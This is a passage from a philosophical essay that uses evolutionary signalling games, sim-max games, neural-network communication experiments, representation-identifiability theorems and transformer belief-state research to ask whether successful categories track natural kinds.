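In Barrett's version, two states, A and B, always alternate. To predict perfectly, the receiver has to answer the signal for A with "B next" and the signal for B with "A next". This is the Ewoks' game with the acts renamed, and it too ends in perfect prediction. Barrett concludes that a purely conventional language can evolve together with a perfectly successful theory. In his view, we cannot use the theory to tell which kinds are conventional and which are "canonical", meaning part of the structure of the world itself, because the theory's success relies on the conventional partition.

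But this example does not establish that conclusion. With two states, only the labels can vary, as Barrett says of the Ewoks. The conventional partitions came from the bottleneck and syntactic games, which involved no prediction.

Barrett's later work closes most of this gap. In *On the Coevolution of Theory and Language*, Barrett (2014) holds that sender-predictor games can produce a succession of languages that all describe the world faithfully, even though their words do not translate into one another. This could not happen with two states and two words, because successful speakers could always translate by keeping or swapping the words. His claim must therefore concern partitions as well as labels.

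Barrett's simulations of changing rewards show how one such language can replace another. He used two senders and numbered both the states and the acts 0, 1, 4 and 5. At first, learners were rewarded most when the act's number matched the state's, and less the further apart the numbers were. He then changed the rewards so that act 4 was best in state 1 and act 1 was best in state 4. In one example, the first sender's words originally meant "0 or 1" and "4 or 5", and after the change they meant "0 or 4" and "1 or 5". The second sender's words meant "0 or 5" and "1 or 4" throughout. Neither of the first sender's new meanings had an equivalent in the old language.

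Both languages could describe every state, so the replacement does not mean that the old one was less faithful to the world. The learners could also have adapted without changing any words, just by having the receiver exchange acts 1 and 4. Barrett similarly says of prediction in the 2014 paper that inquirers may be able to meet their aims by revising their language, their theory or both. If so, different partitions can serve the same predictive task equally well.

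We can also turn the Wookiees' game into a prediction game. Suppose a law takes state 1 to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and so on, with state 8 leading back to state 1. Each morning one state occurs at random, the three senders describe it, and the receiver predicts the state that will follow in the afternoon. If we rename "predict state 2" as "act 1", "predict state 3" as "act 2" and so on, we get exactly the same game as before, including the contents of the urns. Near-perfect prediction will therefore evolve about as often as near-perfect signalling did, in roughly 33% of runs with the simpler learning rule and 84% with the other. Each of the 840 systems is still equally likely, so a purely conventional partition can predict perfectly.

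*Prediction Games* (Barrett, Dickson and Purves, 2013) studies worlds whose laws leave the next state partly random. *Epistemology and the Structure of Language* (Barrett and LaCroix, 2020) describes a sender in such a world who tracks how often each signal leads to a correct prediction. If clear morning skies make a dry afternoon likely but not certain, for example, the sender can learn how likely. We could keep such a record for any partition, however arbitrary, so knowing how far to trust our predictions is not a sign that our categories are natural.

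### Is success no evidence at all?

Barrett writes that the success of a kind language "is not itself evidence that it tracks canonical kinds", because a successful language can evolve in a world with no canonical kinds. The simulations show that success does not guarantee that a category is natural, but success could still be evidence, just as a medical test can be good evidence of a disease even if some healthy people test positive. Success would be no evidence only if conventional and natural categories were equally likely to succeed (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1).

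Barrett and LaCroix are more cautious, saying the result shows that a language can be ideally successful without picking out natural kinds, but not that our own words for kinds fail to do so.

We can also use the simulations to estimate how strong the evidence could be. Let P(S | C) be the chance that conventional categories succeed. Since no probability can be greater than 1, the likelihood ratio P(S | N) / P(S | C) cannot exceed 1 / P(S | C). All the categories in the eight-state game are conventional, so we can estimate P(S | C) from the share of runs in which they succeeded.

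With the simpler learning rule, that share was 0.329, so success could multiply the odds that the categories are natural by at most about 3. With the rule that also penalised failure, the share was 0.839 and the limit was about 1.2. Success is weaker evidence that a partition is natural when the learner is better at finding some partition that works, which is also why the zoo program's accuracy on its trained task was such weak evidence of natural categories. The exact limits apply only to Barrett's game and these learning rules.

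We may learn something from which partition evolved, even when its success rate is uninformative. Barrett and LaCroix ran games with ten states, ten acts and two words. When the states were equally common, every partition that used both words allowed the same best success rate of one-fifth. But 31% of 1,000 runs ended with five states for each word, although such partitions make up only about 25% of the possible ones.

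They then made one state occur half the time and each of the other nine occur one time in eighteen. The learners' best policy is to respond to one word with the act for the common state, and to the other word with the act for any one state it covers. This succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/18, or about 56%, however the remaining states are divided. Yet 57% of the time, the learners gave the common state its own word and put the other nine under the second word, which is one of 511 ways to divide ten states into two groups.

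The learners' language therefore reflected which state was common, even though other partitions could have been just as successful. Being common does not make a state a natural kind, but an evolved partition can carry information about the world that cannot be inferred from its success rate. Someone who knew how the learning rule worked could recover some of that information.

### When a law favours one partition

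The eight Wookiee states have no causes or similarities that could make one grouping more natural than another. A realist might expect predictive success to be more informative in a world that has them. Purves (2023), in *Conventionality and causality in Lewis-type evolutionary prediction games*, adds causal structure to prediction games. He argues that Barrett's sceptical argument can be challenged in these richer worlds, but can also be extended to them, leading to a more thorough scepticism. O'Connor (2016), in *Games and Kinds*, finds that in sim-max games, where near misses also earn some reward, words can reflect the structure of properties and still be conventional.

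A law can favour one partition even when predictive success does not reveal which one. Suppose, for example, that a world cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. Two senders, with two words each, describe the current state, and a receiver predicts the next state. There are three ways to split the four states into two equal groups.

| Words | Groups | What happens at the next step |
|---|---|---|
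| odd / even | {1, 3} and {2, 4} | always changes |
| low / high | {1, 2} and {3, 4} | changes from 2 and 4, stays the same from 1 and 3 |
| outer / inner | {1, 4} and {2, 3} | changes from 1 and 3, stays the same from 2 and 4 |

Any two of these pairs of words identify the state. "Odd" and "low" together mean state 1, for example, and so do "low" and "outer". The senders could therefore evolve any of three languages, and each would allow perfect prediction.

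The pairs differ when we use them alone. If we know only that the current state is odd, we can be certain that the next one will be even. If we know only that it is low, the next state could be low (from 1 to 2) or high (from 2 to 3). Odd/even is the only division of these four states into two groups, equal or unequal in size, that always lets us predict the next group from the current one. The law always takes one whole group to the other, which gives us an objective reason to single out this partition.

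But the learners' rewards don't depend on it. The receiver gets both words and only has to predict the full next state, so a language with low/high and outer/inner is rewarded as much as one that includes odd/even. If the starting state is random in each round, as in the eight-state version, the three languages will evolve equally often, and a third of the perfectly successful ones will have no words for odd and even. An eight-state cycle also has only one division into two groups that predicts its own next value, and only 72 of the 840 successful systems include it. On this task, success is equally likely whether or not a language includes the favoured partition, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and Barrett is right that success is no evidence.

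A different task could reveal the difference. Suppose we reward a receiver for predicting one sender's next word from its current word. With odd/even, the receiver could succeed every time, but with low/high or outer/inner it would be right only half the time. The difference disappears if we ask for the word two steps ahead. All three pairs then allow perfect prediction, because odd stays odd, low becomes high and outer becomes inner.

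Odd/even is not the best choice for every theoretical purpose either. In the language with low/high and outer/inner, an outer state is always followed by a low one and an inner state by a high one. A high state is always followed by an outer one and a low state by an inner one. We therefore need only one current word to predict each new word. If we replace outer/inner with odd/even, we need both current words to predict whether the next state will be low or high. Odd/even is better for someone who wants a category that can be projected on its own, but the language with low/high and outer/inner is better if the aim is for each law to use as few categories as possible.

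## Do categories follow the world's structure when it has some?

In most of Barrett's games, only an exact match earns a reward, but in real life a near miss is often worth something. A slightly underripe apple, for example, still gives most of the benefit of a ripe one. The linguist Gerhard Jäger built partial rewards into signalling games in 2007. In his *similarity-maximising games*, or sim-max games, each state has a position in a space, and each act suits one position best. The players earn most when the actual state is at that position, and less the further away it is.

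These games suit quantities that vary by small degrees, such as size, distance, temperature and ripeness. There are far more degrees of ripeness than words for them, so the players have to group the states, and some groupings now work better for them than others.

### Prototypes and cells

Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009), in *Voronoi Languages*, work out which groupings pay best. The sender sees a state t and sends a word w(t). The receiver answers each word w with a single point i(w) in the same space, which acts as the word's *prototype*. If p(t) is how often state t occurs, and the loss grows with the square of the distance, the players' average loss is

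L = Σ p(t) · (t − i(w(t)))², summed over all states t.

If the prototypes are fixed, the sender minimizes each term of the sum by choosing the word whose prototype is nearest to t. This divides the space into *Voronoi cells*, each containing the states nearer to one prototype than to any other. If the cells are fixed, the receiver does best by answering each word with the average of the states in its cell, weighted by how common they are. In the best language neither player can improve, so every category is a Voronoi cell with its weighted average as the prototype.

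Voronoi cells are always *convex*, so anything between two members of a cell is also a member. A language whose categories are Voronoi cells could have a word for small things, but not a word for tiny and enormous things that leaves out the sizes in between.

When ten equally common states have positions 1 to 10 and the players have two words, the single best division uses one word for states 1 to 5 and the other for 6 to 10. The prototypes are then 3 and 8, and the average loss is 2. Moving the boundary by one state in either direction raises the loss to 2.25. Barrett and LaCroix gave ten equally common states no positions, which made all 511 ways to divide them between two words equally good.

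If the last seven states move seven places to the right, the states form two clusters, one at 1 to 3 and the other at 11 to 17. Under the players' old division of five states to each word, the prototypes become 5.8 and 15. The states at 11 and 12 still have the first word but are nearer to the second prototype, so the sender does better by switching them to the second word. The prototypes then settle at 2 and 14, with the boundary in the gap between the clusters.

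This happens only when the gap is fairly wide. The table gives the average loss for different boundaries, with the lowest in each row in bold.

| Positions of the ten states | Boundary after the 3rd state | After the 4th | After the 5th | After the 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 (no gap) | 3.0 | 2.3 | **2.0** | 2.3 |
| 1 to 3 and 5 to 11 (narrow gap) | 3.0 | **2.6** | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 to 3 and 11 to 17 (wide gap) | **3.0** | 8.0 | 12.1 | 15.9 |

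In the middle row, the best language puts the state at position 5 in the same category as 1, 2 and 3, although it lies across the gap. The language has only two words for all ten states, and keeping the large cluster in one category would hurt its performance more than grouping across the gap does.

A boundary after the third state doesn't prove that there is a gap, either. If the states are back at 1 to 10, but each of the first four is twenty times as common as each of the others, the best boundary falls between 3 and 4, which are both common states. In simulations with many words by Jäger and colleagues, the languages likewise tend to distinguish finely among common states and use one word for large regions of rare ones. Someone who saw only the categories could not tell whether they reflected a gap in the world or how often the speakers encountered each state.

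Learners don't need to calculate any of this. Jäger showed that in a standard model of evolution, in which more successful strategies become more common, a population that has settled on Voronoi categories tends to return to them after a small disturbance. But O'Connor (2014), in *Evolving Perceptual Categories*, reports Elliott Wagner's finding that some languages without Voronoi categories can also persist, though this is less likely when there are many states, as there usually are in real life.

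### Similarity leaves some of the boundaries open

O'Connor uses these games to criticise the view that natural kinds are clusters of properties and that we can expect our words to track them. The first objection is that evolved words can follow the structure of properties and still be conventional.

When the players have a third word for the ten evenly spaced states, the best languages split the states into groups of 3, 3 and 4, in any order. All three orders have the same average loss of 0.9. None of the three partitions is a relabelling of another, so each is a conventional partition. But only states 4 and 7 change groups between them. States 1, 2 and 3 always belong together, as do 5 and 6, and 8, 9 and 10.

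With the wide gap, a three-word language always puts one boundary in the gap and the other inside the large cluster, which it can split into groups of 3 and 4 or 4 and 3. The first boundary therefore follows a division in the world, while the second is partly conventional. Both contribute to the players' success, so we cannot tell from the success rate of the whole language which boundary follows the world's structure.

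The choice can be much larger when states vary in more than one way. Suppose apples vary in size and ripeness, every combination is equally common, and both traits matter equally to the players. The states then fill a square. With two words, one community could distinguish ripe from unripe apples and another big from small ones. Both languages are the best possible, but they classify half of the apples differently. Splitting the square along its diagonal also gives Voronoi cells whose prototypes are their averages. However, Jäger and colleagues calculate that this split has a slightly higher loss (0.111 against 0.104) and show that evolution moves away from it.

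If ripeness varies a little more than size, the square becomes a rectangle, and the best language distinguishes ripe from unripe. A population that already distinguishes big from small may keep doing so, because every small change to its language makes communication worse. This can happen when the long side is less than about 1.22 times the short side. When the sides are 11 and 10, the inferior language has a loss about 12% higher than the best one. So a community can settle on categories that aren't the best for its world and still communicate nearly as well.

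### When payoffs and properties come apart

O'Connor points out that the "distance" between states in a sim-max game depends only on payoffs. We can describe the whole game by listing the states, the acts and the payoff for each combination of state and act, without mentioning a space. If every act earns the same payoff in two states, those states occupy the same position in the game, however different they are in reality.

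Her second and more important objection rests on this. Words and perceptual categories evolve because they help their users act successfully. If success depends on something other than clusters of properties, the categories will follow that instead. In her example, a vervet monkey can use the same pattern to escape leopards and human hunters, so it has no reason to tell them apart and a single category can cover both.

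That category would do badly on the induction test from the first section. A zoologist who knows that one member has spots and four legs cannot expect the next to have them. The monkey can still make one reliable induction, that the same escape will work again, which is all it needs for its payoffs. O'Connor doubts the assumption, common among defenders of cluster kinds, that grouping things by their properties leads straightforwardly to successful generalisation, because whether it does depends on which generalisations the user needs.

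The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks we have no reason to expect perceptual categories to track natural properties, because evolution rewards fitness rather than accuracy. O'Connor replies that this strong anti-realism needs a further assumption, that payoffs have little to do with how the world is. In many cases, a small difference in the world changes the best act only slightly, so perceptual categories will often group similar things together. For example, the same escape suits a leopard 20 feet away and one 21 feet away.

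Categories are less reliable at keeping different things apart than at grouping similar things. O'Connor's other example is human colour vision. A surface's reflectance profile is how much of each wavelength of light it reflects. Surfaces with nearly identical profiles look similar in colour, but surfaces with quite different profiles sometimes do too. Colour categories therefore respect similarity, she writes, "but not necessarily difference".

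She concludes that strong realism and strong anti-realism about perceptual categories are both too simple. The vervet and colour examples suggest that a creature usually separates two things because some difference in the world mattered to it, but when it groups things together, we can infer at most that treating them alike has worked.

O'Connor allows the realist one reply, Dupré's promiscuous realism. Leopards and human hunters have something in common, since a vervet can escape both in the same way. A promiscuous realist can therefore count them together as one kind, in addition to the separate kinds leopard and human. This reply is consistent, but it makes realism much less informative. If any grouping that supports successful action counts as real, calling a successful category real adds little to saying that it succeeded. We would still not know whether the category will support inductions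 that its users never needed.

### Neural networks that signal about pictures

Computer scientists also study signalling games in which the players are neural networks. These games are the most common type of system in this research, according to *ELCC* (2024), a collection of languages that such players have developed. In the most basic version, which is close to Barrett's set-up, the states are arbitrary symbols that are all equally common, and no two are more alike than any other two. Other versions use photographs, which resemble one another to different degrees.

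In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found that two players could communicate almost perfectly about photographs without sorting them by what they showed. The sender and the receiver saw the same two pictures, which showed two of 463 kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knew which picture was the target and sent one of 100 symbols, and the receiver had to pick the target. Both earned a reward if the receiver picked correctly. The players received the output of a network that had already learned to name objects in photographs, rather than raw pixels, so information about the objects was available from the start.

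To compare how the players represented the pictures, the researchers measured how similar each pair of pictures was in the sender's representations, in the receiver's, and in the original input. They then compared these three sets of similarities using a correlation that is 1 when two sets rank the pairs in the same order and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. In the 96 of 100 runs where the players learned to communicate, the sender and receiver had an average correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. In the four failed runs, both players stayed closer to the input.

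Pictures of the same kind of object became less alike in the sender's representations. Two avocados went from an input similarity of 0.82 to −0.27, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. This suggests that the players had not merged all beavers, for example, into a single "beaver" category, even though they never had to tell two beavers apart. Merging would also have changed the similarities, but by making pictures of the same kind of object more alike.

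This is partly because the reward did not depend on what the two pictures showed. Any difference between them was enough to identify the target. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares such a strategy to a hash code, a short string that a computer calculates from a file to identify it without describing its contents.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also changed the game so that the receiver saw different pictures from the sender, for example another beaver and another bayonet. Details of a single photograph were then of little use, and the reward depended more on what pictures of the same kind have in common. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. In those runs, the players' representations of pictures of the same kind still became less alike, but by less than before, and their representations of pictures from the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, became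 slightly more alike. The correlations between the two players' representations and the input rose only to 0.40 and 0.37. The representations therefore moved in the direction O'Connor's argument predicts, but not very far.

In the experiment's best-known result, the players could also communicate about random noise. They picked the right one of two noise inputs 95% of the time after training on the first game and 87% of the time after training on the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the players had extracted no information about kinds of object.

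The noise test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a player with object categories might also have passed it. If a sender used a feature for how beaver-like something is, two random inputs would usually differ on that feature too, and the sender could still signal "the more beaver-like one". Success on noise shows only that the players did not need recognisable objects.

Another of their results suggests the opposite. Players trained on the second game succeeded 83% of the time on new pictures when the sender and the receiver saw different photographs. They could hardly have done this without using something that pictures of the same kind tend to share. The experiment does establish that two networks can succeed and agree almost perfectly on which inputs are similar, even when those similarities differ greatly from the ones in the input itself.

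Another network produced those similarities in the input. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that most such studies give the players features from a vision network that does not change during the game. These studies can therefore show how a language relates to its input, but not how communication might change the players' perception.

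### Loss in place of payoff

Training adjusts a network to lower its average score on a *loss function*, a rule that scores how bad each output is. The loss function therefore has the same role as the payoff. Jäger and colleagues already formulate their game as a problem of minimising expected loss.

This lets us say which inputs count as similar for a network. Let p(y | x) be the probability that y is the correct answer for input x. If two inputs have the same p(y | x) for every y, then every possible output has the same expected loss for both, so treating them alike doesn't increase the network's expected loss. A trout and a dolphin both belong in a tank, so separating them wouldn't lower the zoo program's loss, and they are similar for the program in the way that leopards and hunters are for the vervet.

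Inputs can also be nearly alike in this sense. Suppose the zoo has equal numbers of otters and seals, and keeps 60% of the otters and 70% of the seals in tanks and the rest in paddocks. Suppose the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the program assigned to the correct answer, a common choice for classifiers. If the program gives both animals a 65% chance of being in a tank, its average loss on them rises by only about 0.006. If it gives both trout and horses an equal chance of a tank or a paddock, its average loss on them rises from 0 to about 0.69. As in a sim-max game, ignoring a small difference does less harm than ignoring a large one, but here the size of the difference depends on where the animals are kept rather than on how much they resemble each other.

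If the program also had to predict which animals give milk, merging the trout with the dolphin would lead to errors. The program therefore has to follow zoology's distinctions more closely when more of them affect the correct answers.

The comparison is weaker for merging. Players in a sim-max game have to use one word for different states because they have too few words. A network whose representation contains hundreds of numbers has no such shortage. The loss gives it no reason either to separate the trout from the dolphin or to combine them, and two networks with the same loss could differ on this.

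## If two models predict equally well, must their internal variables agree?

Two networks can sort their inputs into the same cells and still have different features. Suppose a model computes its output as g(h(x)), and let T be any invertible transformation of the representation h(x), with inverse T⁻¹. A second model could compute T(h(x)), apply T⁻¹ and then apply g. Because T⁻¹ undoes T, both models give the same output for every input, including inputs nobody has tried.

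Suppose the zoo program represents each animal by two numbers, a for swimming and b for flying, and the zoo acquires a duck, which does both. Let T rotate every representation by 45 degrees, so that the new numbers are

u = (a − b)/√2 and v = (a + b)/√2.

| Animals | (a, b) | (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Trout, salmon, dolphin | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Sparrow, bat | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Duck | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
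| Horse | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both versions divide the animals into the same four cells. But if we call a feature active when it is above 0.5, a is active for the animals that swim and b for those that fly, while u is active for those that swim but don't fly and v for all except the horse. The rest of the program can easily adjust to the new variables. If it used to score the tank as 4a, it can now use 2.83u + 2.83v, which still gives 4 for the trout and the duck and 0 for the sparrow and the horse.

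Neither pair is more basic than the other. We can define each in terms of the other, as with Goodman's "green" and "grue". For example, a is (u + v)/√2.

The rotated model still encodes swimming as activity along a diagonal direction, so a linear probe could find it. The rotation only removes our reason to read features off the axes. T could also bend the space, and then swimming might not lie along any single direction. Equal predictions alone do not rule out any of these changes, though a particular network may be unable to make some of them because its later layers can compute only certain functions.

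### Why independence does not single out the variables

Requiring a model's variables to vary independently of one another determines them only under further assumptions. *Independent component analysis* uses independence to recover hidden sources from mixtures, such as two speakers' voices from two microphones. If each recording is a weighted sum of the voices and at most one voice has a normal distribution (a bell curve), we can recover the voices up to their order and scale. But Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that if the mixing can be any nonlinear function, infinitely many different sets of independent variables fit the same data.

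The 45-degree rotation shows why. Suppose a and b now vary continuously and independently, each with the same normal distribution centred on zero. The probability density at a point then depends only on its distance from the origin, which rotation doesn't change. So u and v are also independent, with the same distribution as a and b. If the original variables have other continuous distributions, we can stretch each one separately until it is normal, rotate, and undo the stretching. This again gives two independent variables, each of which depends on both of the old ones.

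Francesco Locatello and colleagues applied an argument of this kind to neural networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Researchers call a representation *disentangled*, roughly, when each of its numbers follows one underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour. The paper's theorem concerns learners that see only unlabelled inputs generated from two or more independent factors. For any such set of factors, we can construct another set that produces exactly the same distribution of inputs but is entangled with the first. "Entangled" here means that changing any one of the original factors changes all the new ones (Locatello, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, 2021).

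A representation that is disentangled for one set of factors must therefore be entangled for the other. Collecting more inputs cannot show which set generated the data, because both produce the same distribution of inputs, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1.

The theorem covers only independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) expects a similar result for dependent ones. The theorem also allows any generative process. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real processes may have structure that the theorem ignores, and that some learning methods may naturally find the true factors. If a method does find them, the explanation must include its inductive bias, because the inputs alone do not favour those factors.

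### What exactly equal predictions fix

The results are more encouraging for models that predict labels or words. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that score each possible output y by multiplying the representation h(x) with a list of weights w(y), entry by entry, and adding up. The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

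p(y | x) = exp(h(x) · w(y)) / Σ exp(h(x) · w(y′)), summed over all outputs y′.

Many classifiers and language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, end with a step of this form. The proof is short. When we divide the probabilities of two outputs, y₁ and y₂, the sum cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] = h(x) · (w(y₁) − w(y₂)).

If a second model with representation h* and weights w* always gives the same probabilities, then

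h(x) · (w(y₁) − w(y₂)) = h*(x) · (w*(y₁) − w*(y₂)).

Each pair of outputs gives one such equation. Suppose h(x) contains M numbers, and we can find M pairs whose weight differences are linearly independent in both models, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. We can then solve the M equations to get h(x) = A h*(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input, so the representations are *identifiable* up to a linear map. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement on the pairs the *diversity condition*. It requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models usually have enough, since they choose among tens of thousands of word pieces, or *tokens*.

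A linear map keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. So if a flat boundary separates the swimmers from the other animals in one model, or the duck's representation is the sum of the trout's and the sparrow's, the same is true in the other model. But the map can rotate the axes and change lengths and angles, so the predictions do not determine whether swimming and flying each have their own axis, or even whether their directions are at right angles.

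If the zoo has only tanks and aviaries, with weights (4, 0) and (0, 4), the diversity condition fails because there are two numbers but only one pair of outputs. The log-odds of a tank over an aviary are 4(a − b), so a + b has no effect on any prediction. The duck and the horse both get even odds, so one model could represent them far apart and another could merge them.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that two next-token predictors of this form give the same probabilities exactly when a suitable linear map relates the parts of their representations that affect the output. This holds even if the representations differ in size. The part that affects the output has the same number of dimensions in every model with the same predictions, and in the tank-and-aviary example that number is one. The rest of the representation can differ in any way.

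Marconato and colleagues used this to explain why researchers find similar linear patterns in many language models. For example, we could give a model a text, append the question "Is the text written in English?", and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Sometimes a linear probe can recover these probabilities from the model's representation of the text alone. If this linear relationship involves only the parts of the representation that affect the output, it holds either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them.

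Such a shared property need not correspond to anything natural. In many models, the difference between the weights for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that affects the output, this means that in every context, the log-odds between the words in one pair are the same constant multiple of the log-odds in the other. Marconato and colleagues note that the same could in principle hold for random strings of characters. When it holds for meaningful words, they think it probably reflects a regularity in how people write. We would still need other tests to show that this regularity follows a natural division in what people write about.

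### Nearly equal predictions

Real networks never match each other's probabilities exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with nearly matching probabilities can have very different representations. They measured the difference in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities and is zero when the distributions are identical.

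In their construction, each output has a weight vector of length ρ with its own direction, and each input's representation lies closest to the vector for its most probable output. The second model shuffles the directions among the outputs and moves the input representations to match. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the same answers. In one simulated pair, the divergence fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates the representations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

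This is compatible with the exact theorem, which relies on the ratios between the probabilities of all outputs, including very improbable ones. Suppose two models are almost certain that a picture shows a cat. One gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a billion and "chair" one in a trillion, while the other reverses these values. This disagreement adds very little to the divergence, but the log-odds of "spaceship" over "chair" are 6.9 in one model and −6.9 in the other. The probabilities of wrong answers could reveal information about the representations, but training on the right answers does little to make models agree on those probabilities.

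Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one model, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in a retrained version they lay between the cars and the horses. The two models had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. This pair shows that models with similar losses can have different representations, but because their divergence was about 1.1, it doesn't show the same for models with nearly identical probabilities. Both models also represented each image with only two numbers, far fewer than usual.

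Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter distance between distributions, based on how differences in log-probabilities vary, and proved that a small enough distance guarantees similar representations. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the guarantee to apply. In simpler simulated tasks, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. All of these theorems concern only the last representation before the output, and Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem.

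### The coarsest partition that predicts everything

Another approach is to look for the simplest internal states that predict as well as possible. In computational mechanics, two pasts belong to the same *causal state* when they give the same probabilities for every possible future, however long. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* (2001) that causal states predict as well as the entire past and that no equally good predictor has simpler states.

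Another partition of the pasts can predict equally well only if each of its cells lies inside a single causal state, apart from pasts that have probability zero. If a cell contained pasts from two causal states, the predictor would have to give both the same forecast, although their futures have different probabilities, and some of its forecasts would be worse. The other partition can therefore split causal states but not merge them. This is why *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the causal states as the coarsest partition that keeps all the predictive information. Any partition that predicts equally well and is equally simple must be the same one, except perhaps for its labels.

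The golden mean process, which *The Elusive Present* (2015) analyses, produces 0s and 1s, with a 0 after every 1 and a fair coin toss after every 0. A predictor that stores the last two symbols needs three states, because 11 never occurs.

| Last two symbols | How often | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Causal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/2 | last symbol was 0 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/2 | last symbol was 0 |
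| 01 | 1/3 | 0 | last symbol was 1 |

Every future sequence has the same probability after 00 as after 10. We can therefore merge these two states without making predictions worse, which leaves two causal states. If we merged 00 with 01 instead, the best forecast for the merged state would be a 1/4 chance of a 1, which is wrong for both.

Shalizi and Crutchfield measure simplicity by the entropy of the states, −Σ p log₂ p, which is the average memory in bits. The three-state predictor uses log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The causal states, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, use about 0.918 bits, as *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) also finds.

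The extra memory does not improve the forecasts, but a predictor can easily end up with it. *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies*, which uses causal states to describe crystals, shows how labeling states by the last two symbols produces this redundant version. A network trained only to predict would get the same loss with two states, three, or many more.

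Minimality fixes the cells of the partition but not the features that describe them, as in Barrett's eight-state game. The partition also depends on what we want to predict. For example, the coarsest partition that predicts the zoo's enclosures perfectly is unique, but it groups the dolphin with the trout.

### Belief states in transformers

A *hidden Markov model* moves between hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols often cannot be sure which state the model is in, but can calculate the probability of each one. This list of probabilities is called a *belief state*.

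*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that repeatedly generates a 0, then a 1, then a random symbol that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle, with each position equally likely, and sees a 0. This was either the fixed 0 or the random symbol. Since the random symbol is 0 only half the time, the observer should assign probability 2/3 to the fixed 0 and 1/3 to the random symbol.

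If the observer sees 0 and then 1, the 1 must have been the fixed 1, because a 0 always follows the random symbol. The next symbol is therefore random and the one after it is certainly 0. After 1 and then 0, the next symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 with probability 1/4. These two belief states give the same forecast for the next symbol but not for later ones.

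Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol of such processes. They used linear regression to look for the belief states in the network's *residual stream*, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible points form a fractal. The researchers found a close copy of this fractal in a two-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional residual stream. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

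For Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities already have much the same geometry as the belief states, so a network could show this pattern without keeping any information about later symbols. A better test is a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-symbol forecast. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol forecasts (0.31). Recovering the belief states required combining all the layers, since no single layer represented them well.

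They did not test whether the network uses the belief states to make its predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions, can carry out a constrained form of belief updating.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) considers two agents that respond to each other, and proves that if beliefs about them start out uncorrelated, the joint belief state remains a product of two separate ones. If each agent has three hidden states, a model could store the joint belief state as eight numbers or the two separate ones as four in total. Both contain the same information. The paper hypothesizes that transformers represent each agent's belief state separately and use these representations.

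Even when a process has a unique set of belief states, a transformer can predict it perfectly without representing those states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one that Rick Goldstein built by hand for the process with the two random bits. The linear geometry in the trained networks is therefore evidence about which solutions training tends to find. A transformer also does not have to compress the past into causal states, because it can look back at the earlier symbols at every step. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the complete belief state to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could keep only a compressed version.

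### What can remove the freedom

We need a further condition to choose between (a, b) and (u, v), and interventions could provide one. If a keeper clips the duck's wings, (a, b) changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0), so only b changes. In the rotated version, both u and v change. Requiring each intervention to change a single number therefore rules out the rotation, but only if we know that the keeper changed a single underlying quantity.

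*Varied environments* can help even when nobody intervenes. In the example with normal distributions, u and v were independent because a and b had the same variance. Suppose that in another zoo, a and b are still independent but the variance of a is four times that of b. The correlation between u and v is then 0.6, so only a and b are independent in both zoos. Undoing arbitrary nonlinear mixing generally requires more environments and further assumptions. The definition of a natural latent includes another condition, that each part of a system should reveal the variable on its own.

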